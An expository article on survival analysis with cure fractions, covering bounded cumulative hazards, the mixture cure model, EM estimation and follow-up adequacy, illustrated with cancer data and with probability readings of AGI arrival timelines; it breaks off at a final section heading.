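# Mixture cure models and defective distributions for events that may never occur

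## Survival functions, hazards and probability that does not add up to one

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies waiting times, such as the time until a patient relapses or a machine fails. Its standard models assume that every unit eventually has the event, but for many events this is false. Some patients never relapse, and some people who lose a job never find another. Cure models assign a probability to the event never happening. The name comes from medicine, and the same models are often called split population models in economics and limited-failure population models in engineering.

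In *Cure models in survival analysis*, Amico and Van Keilegom (2017) illustrate the medical case with 286 patients whose breast cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. The event is a distant metastasis, the spread of the cancer to other parts of the body. The estimated share of patients without one falls for some years, levels off at around 60% and stays there for roughly 2,770 days. A few of the remaining patients may still develop a metastasis, but the length of the plateau and what doctors know about the disease suggest that most never will.

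The same formulas apply to a technology that no one has built, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the numbers in them mean something different. AGI is roughly an AI system that can do the intellectual work people can do, though definitions vary. A forecaster may think AGI fairly likely within ten years and also allow one chance in five that no one ever builds it. This forecast concerns a single event rather than a group of 286, so the one in five is a credence, a degree of belief in a single proposition.

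### Waiting times, hazards and censoring

Let T be the time until the event, counted from a fixed start such as the day of surgery. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t:

S(t) = P(T > t).

It starts at S(0) = 1 and can only fall or stay level. The density f(t) is the speed at which it falls, so that f(t) times a short interval dt is the probability that the event lands in that interval. The hazard h(t) is the rate of the event at time t among units that have not yet had it:

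h(t) = f(t) / S(t).

Suppose 1,000 patients start, 500 are still free of relapse after five years, and 10 of those relapse during the sixth. The density is then about 0.01 per year, because the 10 relapses are divided by all 1,000 patients who started. The hazard is about 0.02 per year, because they are divided by only the 500 who were still free of relapse.

Adding up the hazard from 0 to t yields the cumulative hazard H(t), which Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, his lecture notes at Princeton, describes as the sum of the risks one faces on the way to t. It is not a probability and can exceed one. Its link with S(t) takes two steps. Since f(t) is minus the slope of S(t), the ratio f(t)/S(t) is minus the slope of log S(t). Integrating both sides from 0 to t, with log S(0) = 0, then leaves log S(t) = −H(t), or

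S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

With a constant hazard λ this becomes the exponential distribution, S(t) = exp(−λt), whose mean is 1/λ.

Real data rarely contain T for every unit. Censoring means that observation ends before the event, so we know only that T is later than the last observation. If C is the time at which observation would end, the record contains the smaller of T and C and an indicator of which one it is. A unit whose event is observed must have been susceptible, meaning that it was eventually going to have the event. A censored unit may be susceptible but not yet have had the event, or it may be one that never will. In the breast cancer data, 179 of the 286 records are censored, and 88.3% of those end after the last observed metastasis.

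### A bounded cumulative hazard

The never-occurring fraction, π, is the level to which S(t) falls as t grows without bound. Medical papers call it the cure fraction or cure rate. A hazard cannot be negative, so H(t) never decreases, and it either climbs past every number or settles towards a finite limit H(∞). In the first case exp(−H(t)) goes to zero and the event is certain. In the second,

π = exp(−H(∞)) > 0.

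The event has a positive probability π of never happening if and only if the cumulative hazard stays bounded. A survival curve that levels off at π = 0.6 has a total hazard of about 0.51 over all time. The total is about 1.61 for π = 0.2 and 3.00 for π = 0.05.

The criterion concerns the whole future, so a period of low hazard is little evidence of whether it is met. Neither is a declining hazard, unless it declines fast enough. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, simulated event times for two groups of 2,500 under the same hazard, a sine wave that comes close to zero around t = 2.5, 6.5, 10.5 and so on. The cumulative hazard grows to infinity, so every unit eventually has the event and the true never-occurring fraction is zero. When they ended observation at random times between t = 2 and t = 3, both estimated survival curves looked flat, the standard statistical tests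 supported a plateau, and a fitted cure model estimated the never-occurring fraction at 0.560 in one group and 0.539 in the other. When they moved the end of observation to between 6 and 7, the tests again supported a plateau, but the estimates fell to about 0.25. They grant that such a hazard may look contrived, but the point does not depend on its shape, because data bear on H(t) only up to the last censoring time and π depends on all of it.

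### Infinity as a possible value

When π is above zero, the density integrates to 1 − π over all finite times instead of one. There are two ways to describe this.

One is to accept the shortfall. A distribution of event times whose total probability is one is proper, and one that falls short is defective, or improper. The general form in *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026), a systematic review, writes S(t) as the missing probability plus the density still to come:

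S(t) = π + ∫ₜ^∞ f(u) du, with ∫₀^∞ f(u) du = 1 − π.

The other way is to let T take the value ∞ and put the missing probability there as a lump, or atom. In *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals*, Vila, Nakano and Dorea (2026) build this variable by setting T = ∞ with probability π and otherwise drawing T from an ordinary proper distribution. The probability of an event by any finite time t is the same as before, and the total, including infinity, is one. Removing the point at infinity gives the defective distribution, so Vila and colleagues call the difference "merely terminological", which is right as far as probabilities go. Similarly, Amico and Van Keilegom suggest simulating such data by giving the units that never have the event a very large time, for example 10,000.

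The meaning of the atom is less settled, at least in medicine, because patients who do not relapse still die. Putter and Andersen reanalysed data on 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died in remission. If one treats those deaths as censoring, the survival curves for relapse flatten after about 120 months, at 0.847 for patients up to age 30 and 0.866 for older ones. These levels describe a hypothetical world in which nobody dies in remission. Putter and Andersen prefer to model relapse and death as competing risks, and they think cure models make little sense where the event includes death from any cause. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, are more lenient. They interpret the cure fraction in such studies as the share of long-term survivors, whose hazard becomes negligible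 after enough follow-up. On that reading, π is a useful approximation over some span of years, although the true limit of S(t) is zero.

### Means, medians and a "two-year timeline"

The two descriptions differ only in the mean. For a proper distribution, the mean waiting time equals the area under S(t). If S(t) never drops below π, that area is infinite for any π above zero, even one in a thousand. Under the defective description, units that never have the event have no waiting time to average, so the mean is undefined.

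Koby Lewis (2026), in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that people say "I have a two-year timeline" without saying which feature of their probability distribution the two years describe. The figure cannot be the mean if there is any probability that AGI never arrives, because the mean is then infinite. Lewis says AGI might never arrive because a catastrophe it did not cause comes first, or because development is banned indefinitely. The catastrophe is a competing event in Putter and Andersen's sense, but Lewis counts it towards the probability of never. He proposes two other readings, the conditional mean over the cases in which AGI does arrive and the median or another percentile of the whole distribution. He thinks the second is the usual one, since the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the research group Epoch AI and the expert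 survey ESPAI all use it. A reader replied that he usually thinks of the mode, the most likely date, which tends to make timelines shorter.

An example shows how far these can lie apart. Let π = 0.2, and suppose that if the event happens, its time is exponential with a mean of 10 years. Then

S(t) = 0.2 + 0.8 exp(−t/10).

| t (years) | S(t) | H(t) | h(t) per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.080 |
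| 5 | 0.685 | 0.378 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.494 | 0.705 | 0.060 |
| 20 | 0.308 | 1.177 | 0.035 |
| 40 | 0.215 | 1.539 | 0.007 |
| ∞ | 0.200 | 1.609 | 0 |

The unconditional median, where S(t) = 0.5, is 9.8 years. Conditional on the event ever occurring, the median is 6.9 years and the mean is 10 years. The conditional mean is close to the unconditional median only by coincidence. The mode is today, because the density is highest at the start. The unconditional mean is infinite, because the event may never occur. The same beliefs thus support a "timeline" of zero, seven or ten years, or an infinite one, depending on which summary is reported.

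Putting the defective density into the usual formula for a mean, the integral of t·f(t), gives a misleading 8 years. This is the conditional mean multiplied by 0.8, and it is an average over all cases only if we count those in which the event never occurs as having it at time zero.

If π is above one half, S(t) never falls to 0.5 and there is no median. (At exactly one half there is a median only if the curve reaches its plateau in finite time.) The curve for the breast cancer patients levels off near 60%, so there is no time by which half of them have had a metastasis. With the same exponential times as before, the unconditional median grows without limit as π approaches one half from below, while the conditional median stays at 6.9 years. At π = 0.45 the unconditional median is 24 years. Other percentiles follow the same rule. The time by which the event has happened with probability q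 exists if q is below 1 − π and does not exist if q is above it. For π = 0.2 the 75% point is 27.7 years and there is no 90% point, although the conditional 90% point is 23 years.

Rodríguez makes the same distinction with marriage, between the age by which half the population has married and the age by which half of those who will ever marry have done so. The hazards also differ. Among people who will marry, the conditional hazard at age t is f(t)/(S(t) − π), which is always higher than f(t)/S(t), the unconditional hazard in the whole population. In the example above, the conditional hazard is a constant 0.1 per year, while the unconditional hazard falls from 0.08 towards zero. Usually only the unconditional hazard can be estimated directly from data, because nobody can tell which unmarried people will marry.

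Treating the whole population as susceptible distorts estimates. Amico and Van Keilegom simulated 250 data sets of 300 units, with 32% never having the event, and fitted each with the Cox model, the standard regression for hazards, which does not allow for such units. It overestimated the survival curve of the susceptible units and biased the estimated effects of both covariates (explanatory variables), one upwards and the other downwards. A mixture cure model estimated all of these well, but it had an advantage because the data were simulated from a mixture cure model.

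### Every such curve is a mixture

Take any survival function S(t) whose limit π lies strictly between 0 and 1, whatever formula or mechanism produced it, and define

S_u(t) = (S(t) − π) / (1 − π).

At t = 0 this equals 1. It never rises, because S(t) never rises, and it goes to 0 as S(t) goes to π. So S_u(t) is a proper survival function. Rearranging the definition leads to

S(t) = π + (1 − π) S_u(t),

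which is the form of the mixture cure model that goes back to Boag in 1949. Nor is S_u(t) an algebraic fiction. The probability that the event comes after t but does come is S(t) − π, and the probability that it comes at all is 1 − π, so their ratio is the chance of still waiting at t, given that the event will happen.

This decomposition is also unique. If the same curve equals a + (1 − a)G(t), where G(t) is another proper survival function, then letting t → ∞ gives a = π, and so G(t) = S_u(t) at every t. But this argument uses the curve at arbitrarily large t. Ten years of follow-up in the example above give the curve only as far as S(10) = 0.494, and every π from 0 up to 0.494 is consistent with that part of the curve.

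Without covariates, the mixture form can therefore express any survival curve that another cure model can. Tsodikov, Ibrahim and Yakovlev (2003), in *Estimating Cure Rates From Survival Data*, advocate the bounded cumulative hazard model, also called the promotion-time model, as an alternative to the mixture. In this model, S(t) = exp(−θF(t)), where F(t) is the distribution function of a proper distribution, so H(t) levels off at θ. Milienos (2020), in *General Families of Cure Rate Models and Some of its Properties*, derives this form from the requirement that H(t) be bounded. With θ = 1.609 and F(t) exponential with a mean of 10 years, π is 0.2 as before, but the conditional median is 3.8 years instead of 6.9. The mixture form can reproduce this curve exactly, but only with an S_u(t) that is not exponential.

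That difference in shape matters when the models include covariates. If a treatment halves θ in the promotion-time model and leaves F(t) unchanged, the never-occurring fraction rises from 0.20 to 0.45 and the conditional median rises from 3.8 to 5.1 years. In a mixture model, a treatment can raise π by the same amount without delaying relapse among those who still relapse.

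## When a falling hazard means the event may never happen

An event can be certain to happen even if its hazard falls to zero, because the probability that it never happens, π = exp(−H(∞)), is positive only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite.

### The integral test

Power laws show where the line runs. Suppose that from some time a onwards the hazard is c·t^(−k), where c and k are positive constants. Whatever happened before a adds only a finite amount, so the question is what the later part adds up to. Integrating from a to a later time x yields

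c·(a^(1−k) − x^(1−k)) / (k − 1) if k is not 1, and c·log(x/a) if k = 1.

If k exceeds 1, the term in x vanishes as x grows, and the total converges to c·a^(1−k)/(k − 1). If k is below 1, the term grows without bound, as does the logarithm at k = 1. A power-law hazard therefore gives a positive π if and only if k exceeds 1.

A hazard of 1/t adds log 2, about 0.69, to the cumulative hazard each time the waiting time doubles. A unit still waiting at year 10 therefore has an even chance of the event by year 20, and one still waiting at year 1,000 has an even chance by year 2,000. Because the chance is the same for every later doubling, the event is certain to happen eventually. A hazard of 1/t² adds 1/(2t) between t and 2t, half of what the previous doubling added. These additions have a finite sum, so the event may never happen.

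Comparing most other hazards with a power of t shows whether their integrals are finite. The integral is finite if the hazard eventually stays below some c·t^(−k) with k above 1, and infinite if it eventually stays above some c/t. A few hazards fall between these bounds, such as 1/(t·log t), which drops faster than 1/t but slower than any t^(−k) with k above 1. Its integral is log(log t), which grows without limit but is only about 3 when t is a billion.

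### Four hazards that start at 3% a year

The table compares four hazards that all start at 0.03 a year. One stays constant, one falls as 1/(33.3 + t), one halves every 20 years (a form of the Gompertz hazard), and one falls as 1/(1 + t/20)².

| Hazard h(t) | H(t) | Event by year 10 | By year 50 | By year 100 | By year 1,000 | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.03t | 26% | 78% | 95% | almost 100% | 0 |
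| 1/(33.3 + t) | log(1 + t/33.3) | 23% | 60% | 75% | 97% | 0 |
| 0.03 × 2^(−t/20) | 0.866 × (1 − 2^(−t/20)) | 22% | 51% | 57% | 58% | 42% |
| 0.03/(1 + t/20)² | 0.6 × t/(20 + t) | 18% | 35% | 39% | 44% | 55% |

For the halving hazard, the total area is 0.03 × 20/log 2 = 0.866, so π = exp(−0.866) = 0.42. For the inverse square, it is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, so π = exp(−0.6) = 0.55. The halving hazard gives the smaller π even though it is the lower of the two after about year 106, because it is higher before then, when most of the area accumulates.

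The mean waiting time is infinite when π is positive, but it can also be infinite when the event is certain. In the second row, the hazard 1/(33.3 + t) gives the survival function 33.3/(33.3 + t). Half of all units have the event within 33 years, but the area under the survival curve grows like log t, so the mean is infinite.

The four hazards are far apart by year 50 because they fall at different speeds from the outset. When hazards start out more alike, a few decades of data may not reveal the limit. For example, three hazards that start at 3% and initially fall at the same speed are 1/(33.3 + t), 0.03/(1 + t/66.7)² and 0.03·exp(−0.03t). The probability of the event by year 20 is 37.5%, 37.0% and 36.3% respectively. Among 1,000 units, the expected counts are 375, 370 and 363 events, and chance alone would move each count by about 15. By year 50 the probabilities are 60%, 58% and 54%, while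 the values of π are 0, 14% and 37%.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The same test works when time is discrete. Let pₙ be the probability that the event happens in year n, given that it has not happened before. The probability that it has not happened by the end of year n is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If no pₙ equals 1, this product goes to zero as n grows exactly when the sum of the pₙ is infinite, because log(1 − p) is close to −p for small p.

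Laplace's rule of succession is the best-known case of a yearly chance that keeps falling. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, p, and assumed that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. If an event has not happened in N trials, the weight on each value of p becomes proportional to (1 − p)^N. The chance of the event on the next trial is the average of p under those weights, 1/(N + 2).

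Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Counting from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, he had 64 failed years by the end of 2020, so the chance for the next year was 1/66. The chance of no AGI in the next 16 years was

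65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80,

which leaves about 20% for AGI by 2036. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the chance of m more failures after N is simply (N + 1)/(N + 1 + m). This goes to zero as m grows, and the event is certain in the end. It is also very slow. Starting from the end of 2020, the rule reaches 50% in 2085 and 90% in 2605.

Eventual success is certain because Laplace's uniform prior puts no probability on p being exactly zero, and if p is any number above zero, enough trials will produce a success. The model treats the task as equally hard every year. The yearly chance of success falls only because each failure shifts belief towards smaller values of p, much as the hazard of a mixed population falls as its high-risk members have their events.

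Davidson thinks the plain rule starts far too high, since it implies that the researchers of 1956 should have expected AGI within ten years with 91% probability. In his more general version, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(F + n/v) after n failures. The chance on the first trial is 1/F, and a larger v, the number of "virtual successes", makes that estimate fall more slowly as failures accumulate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates the effect of v. If the chance starts at 1/100, a hundred failures cut it to 1/200 when v is 1, but only to 1/110 when v is 10. For large n the chance is close to v/n whatever F is, so the chances summed over all trials are always infinite. No choice of F and v therefore gives a positive π, and Davidson has to add one separately, as a weight on AGI being impossible (10% in his central case).

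### Slower growth in computing power and research staff

In an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (March 2025, updated October 2026), Benjamin Todd gives a different reason to expect a falling hazard. He defines AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. He argues that it is most likely to arrive while the inputs to AI research are growing fastest, and that they cannot keep growing at their present pace much beyond 2030.

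The total computing power available for AI now triples every year, and Todd expects this to continue until at least 2028. After that, he thinks the supply of chips will limit growth. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading ones. Once they use all of it, output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories, which need lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML. Todd thinks chip production might then grow by only 20% a year. With chips becoming 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year.

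Research staff are the other input. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress requires an exponentially growing workforce. He expects that growth to slow in the early 2030s. If growth in both inputs slows sharply, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven. He concludes that if AI capable of contributing to AI research does not arrive before 2028–2032, the yearly chance of its arrival "decreases substantially".

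The slowdown is not certain. Todd grants that trillions of dollars in AI revenue might pay for more factories and power plants, and that AI systems might do enough of the research to make up for the shortage of people. Either could keep the hazard from falling.

He also does not claim that AGI may never come. He expects progress to slow gradually rather than halt, and he thinks most of the obstacles can be overcome eventually. Very roughly, he puts 40% on transformative AI in the next few years, 30% on a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% on everything else, including a world that looks fairly normal "for decades". He says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day. The last 30% includes both late arrival and no arrival, so it is not an estimate of π.

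In a note, Todd also suggests that AGI is less likely to arrive in the 2030s than in the next five years, and less likely still in the 2040s. That pattern alone would not show that the hazard falls. Under a constant hazard of 3% a year, the chance that the event happens in the first, second or third decade is 26%, 19% and 14% respectively, because the event is more likely to have already happened by the start of each later decade. The claim about the yearly chance of AGI if it has not arrived by 2028–2032 does imply a falling hazard.

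Even that claim implies only a delay. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress and is 10% a year for five years, after which progress slows to a third of its earlier speed, the middle of Todd's range. The median waiting time rises from 6.9 to 10.8 years, and the 90th percentile rises from 23 to 59 years. But π remains zero, because a constant hazard of 3.3% a year still has an infinite integral. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a similar effect in its reply to a reader's question about its own model. It expects computing power and human labour to grow more slowly further into the future, which helps to spread its uncertainty over more years in the right tail.

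The argument gives a positive π only if the slowdown continues until growth almost stops. We can see this by tying the hazard to growth in computing power instead of calendar time, as Davidson does when he counts each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest system as one trial. Suppose every tripling carries a total hazard of 0.1, which matches 10% a year at today's pace. H(∞) is then 0.1 times the number of future triplings that ever happen. That number is infinite if computing power grows by 50% a year forever. It is also infinite if computing power grows by a fixed amount each year, because the hazard then falls only like 1/t. But if computing power can never exceed 1,000 times its present level, only 6.3 triplings remain, so H(∞) is 0.63 and π is 53%.

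Some kind of ceiling on growth seems likely in the very long run, since nothing physical grows exponentially for ever, but research can continue under a ceiling. A staff of constant size adds the same number of researcher-years every year, and Davidson's alternative definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the total so far. The rate of such trials falls like 1/t, which still has an infinite integral. If each failure also lowers the chance of success on the next trial, as in Laplace's rule, the hazard falls like 1/(t·log t). Its integral is also infinite, but grows so slowly that the event might as well be impossible in practice. Whether π is positive therefore depends on what a field that no longer grows can still discover, and Todd's evidence about chips and staff around 2030 has little bearing on that.

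A delay makes it more likely that AGI never arrives if something else can end the attempt in the meantime, such as the permanent ban or unrelated catastrophe Lewis has in mind. Suppose the hazard of such a ban or catastrophe is a constant 0.5% a year. If the AGI hazard stays at 10%, the chance that the ban or catastrophe comes first is 0.5/10.5, or 4.8%. If the AGI hazard drops to 3.3% after five years, that chance rises to 9.7%. Even when the AGI hazard stays at 10% for as long as AGI remains possible, the hazard at time t given only that AGI has not yet arrived falls towards zero, because AGI is no longer possible in a growing share of the futures without it. The integral of that hazard is finite.

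## The mixture cure model

A hazard also falls when some units could never have had the event in the first place. The mixture cure model describes this case. A fraction π of the units never have the event, and S_u(t) is now the survival function of the others, the susceptible units. Nobody can tell in advance which units are which. The formula is the one that holds for every survival curve with a plateau at π:

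S(t) = π + (1 − π) S_u(t).

The probability 1 − π of being susceptible is the incidence, and S_u(t) is the latency. Either may depend on covariates such as age. Only susceptible units contribute events, so the density is

f(t) = (1 − π) f_u(t),

where f_u(t) is the density of the susceptible units' waiting times. Dividing by S(t) gives the population hazard:

h(t) = (1 − π) f_u(t) / (π + (1 − π) S_u(t)).

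The hazard among susceptible units is h_u(t) = f_u(t)/S_u(t), so we can also write this as

h(t) = h_u(t) × (1 − π) S_u(t) / (π + (1 − π) S_u(t)).

The fraction on the right is the share of susceptible units among those still waiting at time t. In the earlier example, with π = 0.2 and a constant hazard of 10% a year for susceptible units, 800 of every 1,000 units are susceptible at the start. After ten years 294 of them are still waiting, and after forty years only about 15 are, alongside the 200 that will never have the event. The population hazard is 10% times the susceptible share, so it falls from 8% to 6% and then to 0.7%. It falls because susceptible units have the event and leave the waiting group, even though no unit's own risk changes.

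### The chance of never after t event-free years

The same reasoning shows what to believe about a single unit that has gone t years without the event. Before any waiting, the probability that it will never have the event is π. A unit of that kind is certain to be event-free at t, while a susceptible one is event-free with probability S_u(t). By Bayes' rule,

P(never | no event by t) = π / (π + (1 − π) S_u(t)).

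With π = 0.2 and exponential waiting times with a mean of 10 years, the probability that a unit still event-free will never have the event rises from 20% at the start to 29% after 5 years, 40% after 10, 65% after 20 and 93% after 40. The arithmetic is easier in odds, which are π/(1 − π) at the start and π/(1 − π) divided by S_u(t) after t event-free years. In this example, the odds start at 1 to 4 and double every 6.9 years, the median waiting time of a susceptible unit.

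How quickly event-free time raises the probability that the event will never occur depends on the latency. If the mean waiting time of susceptible units is 40 years instead of 10, ten event-free years raise that probability only from 20% to 24%. If no susceptible unit can have the event in the first ten years, those years do not change the probability.

We can also use the formula to find how long a unit must go without the event before the probability that it will never have the event reaches a given level. In the example with a mean of 10 years, that probability reaches 95% after 43 years. Doctors use both calculations. *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, a review by Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), describes a study by Engels and colleagues of over 10.5 million cancer cases of 17 types. Engels and colleagues wanted to find out whether such probabilities could help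 decide which people with a history of cancer should be offered an organ transplant. They concluded that it is reasonable to offer one to patients whose predicted probability of cure is high.

### Boag, Berkson and Gage

Boag (1949) collected records from several English cancer centres and noticed that the survival times of patients who died of the disease roughly followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. He reasoned that ten years after a group of patients was treated at an early stage, their records would show a similar spread of survival times among those who had died, along with a large group who were alive and free of symptoms. One would conclude that treatment had permanently cured some of the patients. His model therefore assumes that a fraction of patients are cured and that the rest die of cancer at lognormally distributed times,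 unless they die of something else first.

The hazard of a lognormal distribution starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. For large t it falls in proportion to (log t)/t, more slowly than 1/t, so its integral is infinite. In Boag's model, uncured patients are therefore certain to die of cancer if nothing else kills them first, even though their risk eventually becomes small. Only the separate fraction π can account for permanent survivors.

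Boag fitted the model to data on 121 women with breast cancer by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. His estimate of the cured share was significantly above zero. An exponential latency fitted these data slightly better than the lognormal, but he preferred the lognormal because it also described the other cancers in his records. Maller and colleagues refitted the data with a Weibull latency, whose hazard is proportional to a power of time, and estimated a shape parameter of 0.88. This was not significantly different from 1, the value at which the Weibull is exponential.

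They also drew the Kaplan-Meier curve for the 121 women, a stepwise estimate of S(t) that assumes no formula. It falls only when someone has the event, each time by the fraction of those still under observation who have it. For Boag's patients it ends at 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.48. The interval is approximate, because the time at which the curve stops falling is itself random. The curve hardly moves after about 90 months, apart from one death at 120.6 months.

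Dividing the curve's final level by its level at time t applies the updating formula without assuming a latency distribution. A woman still alive when the curve is at 0.60 would have an estimated 0.30/0.60, or 50%, chance of being cured. After the last observed death, the estimate is always 100%. Without the one late death, it would have been 100% for every woman alive after about 90 months.

Berkson and Gage (1952), in *Survival Curve for Cancer Patients Following Treatment*, used a simpler function with two parameters, which in the mixture form are a constant π and the rate of an exponential latency. They fitted it with graphs and least squares instead of maximum likelihood to one set of patients with breast cancer and another with stomach cancer, each divided by whether the cancer had spread. The fits were quite good, but some systematic deviations remained and differed between the two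 sets, which suggests that no single replacement for the exponential would have corrected both. Berkson and Gage also calculated life expectancies from the estimates. A life expectancy is finite only if cured patients eventually die of something else, so models of death from any cause usually give them the death rate of people of the same age without the cancer.

### The likelihood under censoring

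Suppose unit i has been observed for tᵢ years. If it had the event at tᵢ, it contributes the density (1 − π) f_u(tᵢ) to the likelihood. If observation ended first, it contributes the probability of being event-free, S(tᵢ). For all units together the likelihood is

L = ∏ (events) (1 − π) f_u(tᵢ) × ∏ (censored) [π + (1 − π) S_u(tᵢ)].

A computer can maximise this directly, as Farewell did in 1982 for a model with a Weibull latency. But each censored unit contributes a sum in which π and the latency are tangled together, so there is usually no formula for the best values. The calculation would be easy if we knew which censored units were susceptible. Write bᵢ = 1 for a susceptible unit and bᵢ = 0 for the others, and dᵢ = 1 if the event was observed and 0 if not. With H_u(t) for the cumulative hazard of susceptible units, the logarithm of the likelihood would then be

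Σ [bᵢ log(1 − π) + (1 − bᵢ) log π] + Σ bᵢ [dᵢ log h_u(tᵢ) − H_u(tᵢ)].

The first sum contains only π and the second only the latency, so we could maximise each on its own.

### The EM algorithm, with one iteration worked out

The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm uses this separation by replacing each unknown bᵢ with its expected value. It starts from initial guesses for π and the latency, then repeats two steps.

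1. In the expectation step, each unit gets a weight wᵢ, the probability that it is susceptible given its record and the current parameter values. A unit that has had the event gets wᵢ = 1. A censored unit gets

   wᵢ = (1 − π) S_u(tᵢ) / (π + (1 − π) S_u(tᵢ)),

   which is one minus the probability of never from the updating formula.

2. In the maximisation step, the weights take the place of the bᵢ, and the two sums are maximised separately. The new π is one minus the average weight. The new latency is the best fit to the susceptible units, with each unit counted in proportion to its weight.

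For an exponential latency with rate λ, h_u(t) = λ and H_u(t) = λt. The second sum is then (number of events) × log λ − λ Σ wᵢtᵢ, which is largest at

λ = (number of events) / Σ wᵢtᵢ.

This is the usual estimate of a constant hazard, events divided by time at risk, except that a unit that is probably not susceptible contributes only part of its time.

Take ten invented patients. Five relapse, after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 years. The other five are free of relapse when observation ends, one after 2 years, one after 5 and three after 10. Start with the guesses π = 0.4 and λ = 0.2. For the patient censored after 5 years, S_u(5) = exp(−1) = 0.368, so the weight is

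0.6 × 0.368 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.368) = 0.221/0.621 = 0.356.

| Patients | Years observed | Relapse | Weight each | Weighted years, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | yes | 1 | 16.00 |
| 1 | 2 | no | 0.501 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 5 | no | 0.356 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 10 | no | 0.169 | 5.06 |

The weights sum to 6.36, so the expected number of susceptible patients is 6.36 out of 10, and the new π is 0.364. The weighted years sum to 23.84, so the new λ is 5/23.84 = 0.210. The expectation step then uses these values to compute new weights. An iteration never lowers the likelihood, and here the estimates converge rather slowly to π = 0.32 and λ = 0.185, which corresponds to a mean waiting time of 5.4 years for susceptible patients.

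Ten patients are far too few to establish that anyone is cured. With π set to zero, the best exponential model has a rate of 5/53, or about 9% a year, because all 53 years of observation now count in full. The ten records are only about 15% less probable under this model than under the best mixture, in which a third of patients are cured and the rest have a hazard of 18.5% a year.

The algorithm also works when the latency has no fixed formula, but the end of the record is then hard to handle. The Kaplan-Meier curve for the ten patients stays at 0.43 after year 6, and with no later events we cannot tell how many of the remaining patients are susceptible. Amico and Van Keilegom describe a common remedy, the zero-tail constraint, which Taylor proposed in 1995. It gives a weight of zero to every unit censored after the last observed event, which treats them all as cured. This would apply to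 the three patients observed for ten years, and the estimate of π would be 0.43 instead of 0.32. Because the constraint can overstate the number of cured units, Peng suggested in 2003 that the latency follow an exponential or Weibull curve after the last event, which reduced the bias in his simulations.

### When the plateau measures π

The plateau of a Kaplan-Meier curve estimates π if follow-up outlasts the latest time at which a susceptible unit can have the event, because any unit still event-free after that time will never have it. If follow-up ends sooner, some units on the plateau are susceptible, and the curve estimates S(t) at the end of follow-up, which is larger than π regardless of sample size. Exponential, Weibull and lognormal latencies have no latest event time, so they can meet this condition only approximately. Maller and colleagues regard the approximation as good enough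 once only a negligible share of susceptible units, say under 1%, would still be event-free. For an exponential latency with a mean of 10 years, that requires 46 years of follow-up. In the invented data set, 16% of the susceptible patients would still be event-free after ten years under the fitted model, so the plateau is at 0.43 while the fitted π is 0.32.

Statistical tests of the condition check whether the longest observation continues well past the last event, which suggests that follow-up was long enough. Maller and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are very sensitive to one or a few late events. The tests can also be wrong in large samples, as they were for Putter and Andersen's sine-wave hazard. The review says that allowing for cured units when there are none does little or no harm, apart from some bias in small data sets. The sine-wave example shows that this is too optimistic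 when follow-up is short.

Knowledge of the disease is a better guide to how much follow-up is enough. Tai and colleagues, cited by Maller and colleagues, analysed American cancer registry data from 1973 to 1999 and found that the survival times of patients who died of their cancer followed lognormal distributions for 42 of 49 cancer sites. The follow-up needed until fewer than 2.25% of these deaths were still to come ranged from 2.6 years for pancreatic cancer to 25.2 years for salivary gland cancer. For 40 sites, the cure rate estimated at that point was within six percentage points of the long-term Kaplan-Meier survival rate. The registry did not go back far enough for breast and thyroid cancer, and Tai and colleagues put the minimum follow-up for a moderately aggressive (Grade II) breast tumour at about 26 years. Harris and Hellman, in *Observations on survival curve analysis with particular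 reference to breast cancer treatment*, had likewise argued that demonstrating a cured group in breast cancer takes more than ten years of follow-up.

When follow-up is too short, one can try to extrapolate. Escobar-Bach, Van Keilegom and colleagues developed corrections that use the way the curve is flattening at the end of the record to estimate how much further it will fall. For example, suppose the latency is exponential with a mean of 10 years and π = 0.2. S(t) falls by 0.315 in the first five years and by 0.191 in the next five, a ratio of 0.607. If every later five-year fall is also 0.607 times the one before, the falls add up to 0.315/(1 − 0.607) = 0.80, so π is 0.2. Ten years of data are then enough to recover π, although S(t) is still 0.494 at that point.

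But the result assumes that the curve keeps flattening in the same way. Suppose instead that the hazard is 1/(10 + t), so that S(t) = 10/(10 + t) and the event is certain. The curve falls by 0.333 in the first five years and by 0.167 in the next five. The same calculation gives a total fall of 0.667 and a π of one third, when the true value is zero. Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom have a separate correction for latencies with such heavy tails, but choosing between the two corrections requires knowing what kind of tail the latency has, and the data don't extend far enough to show that.

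### The 286 breast cancer patients

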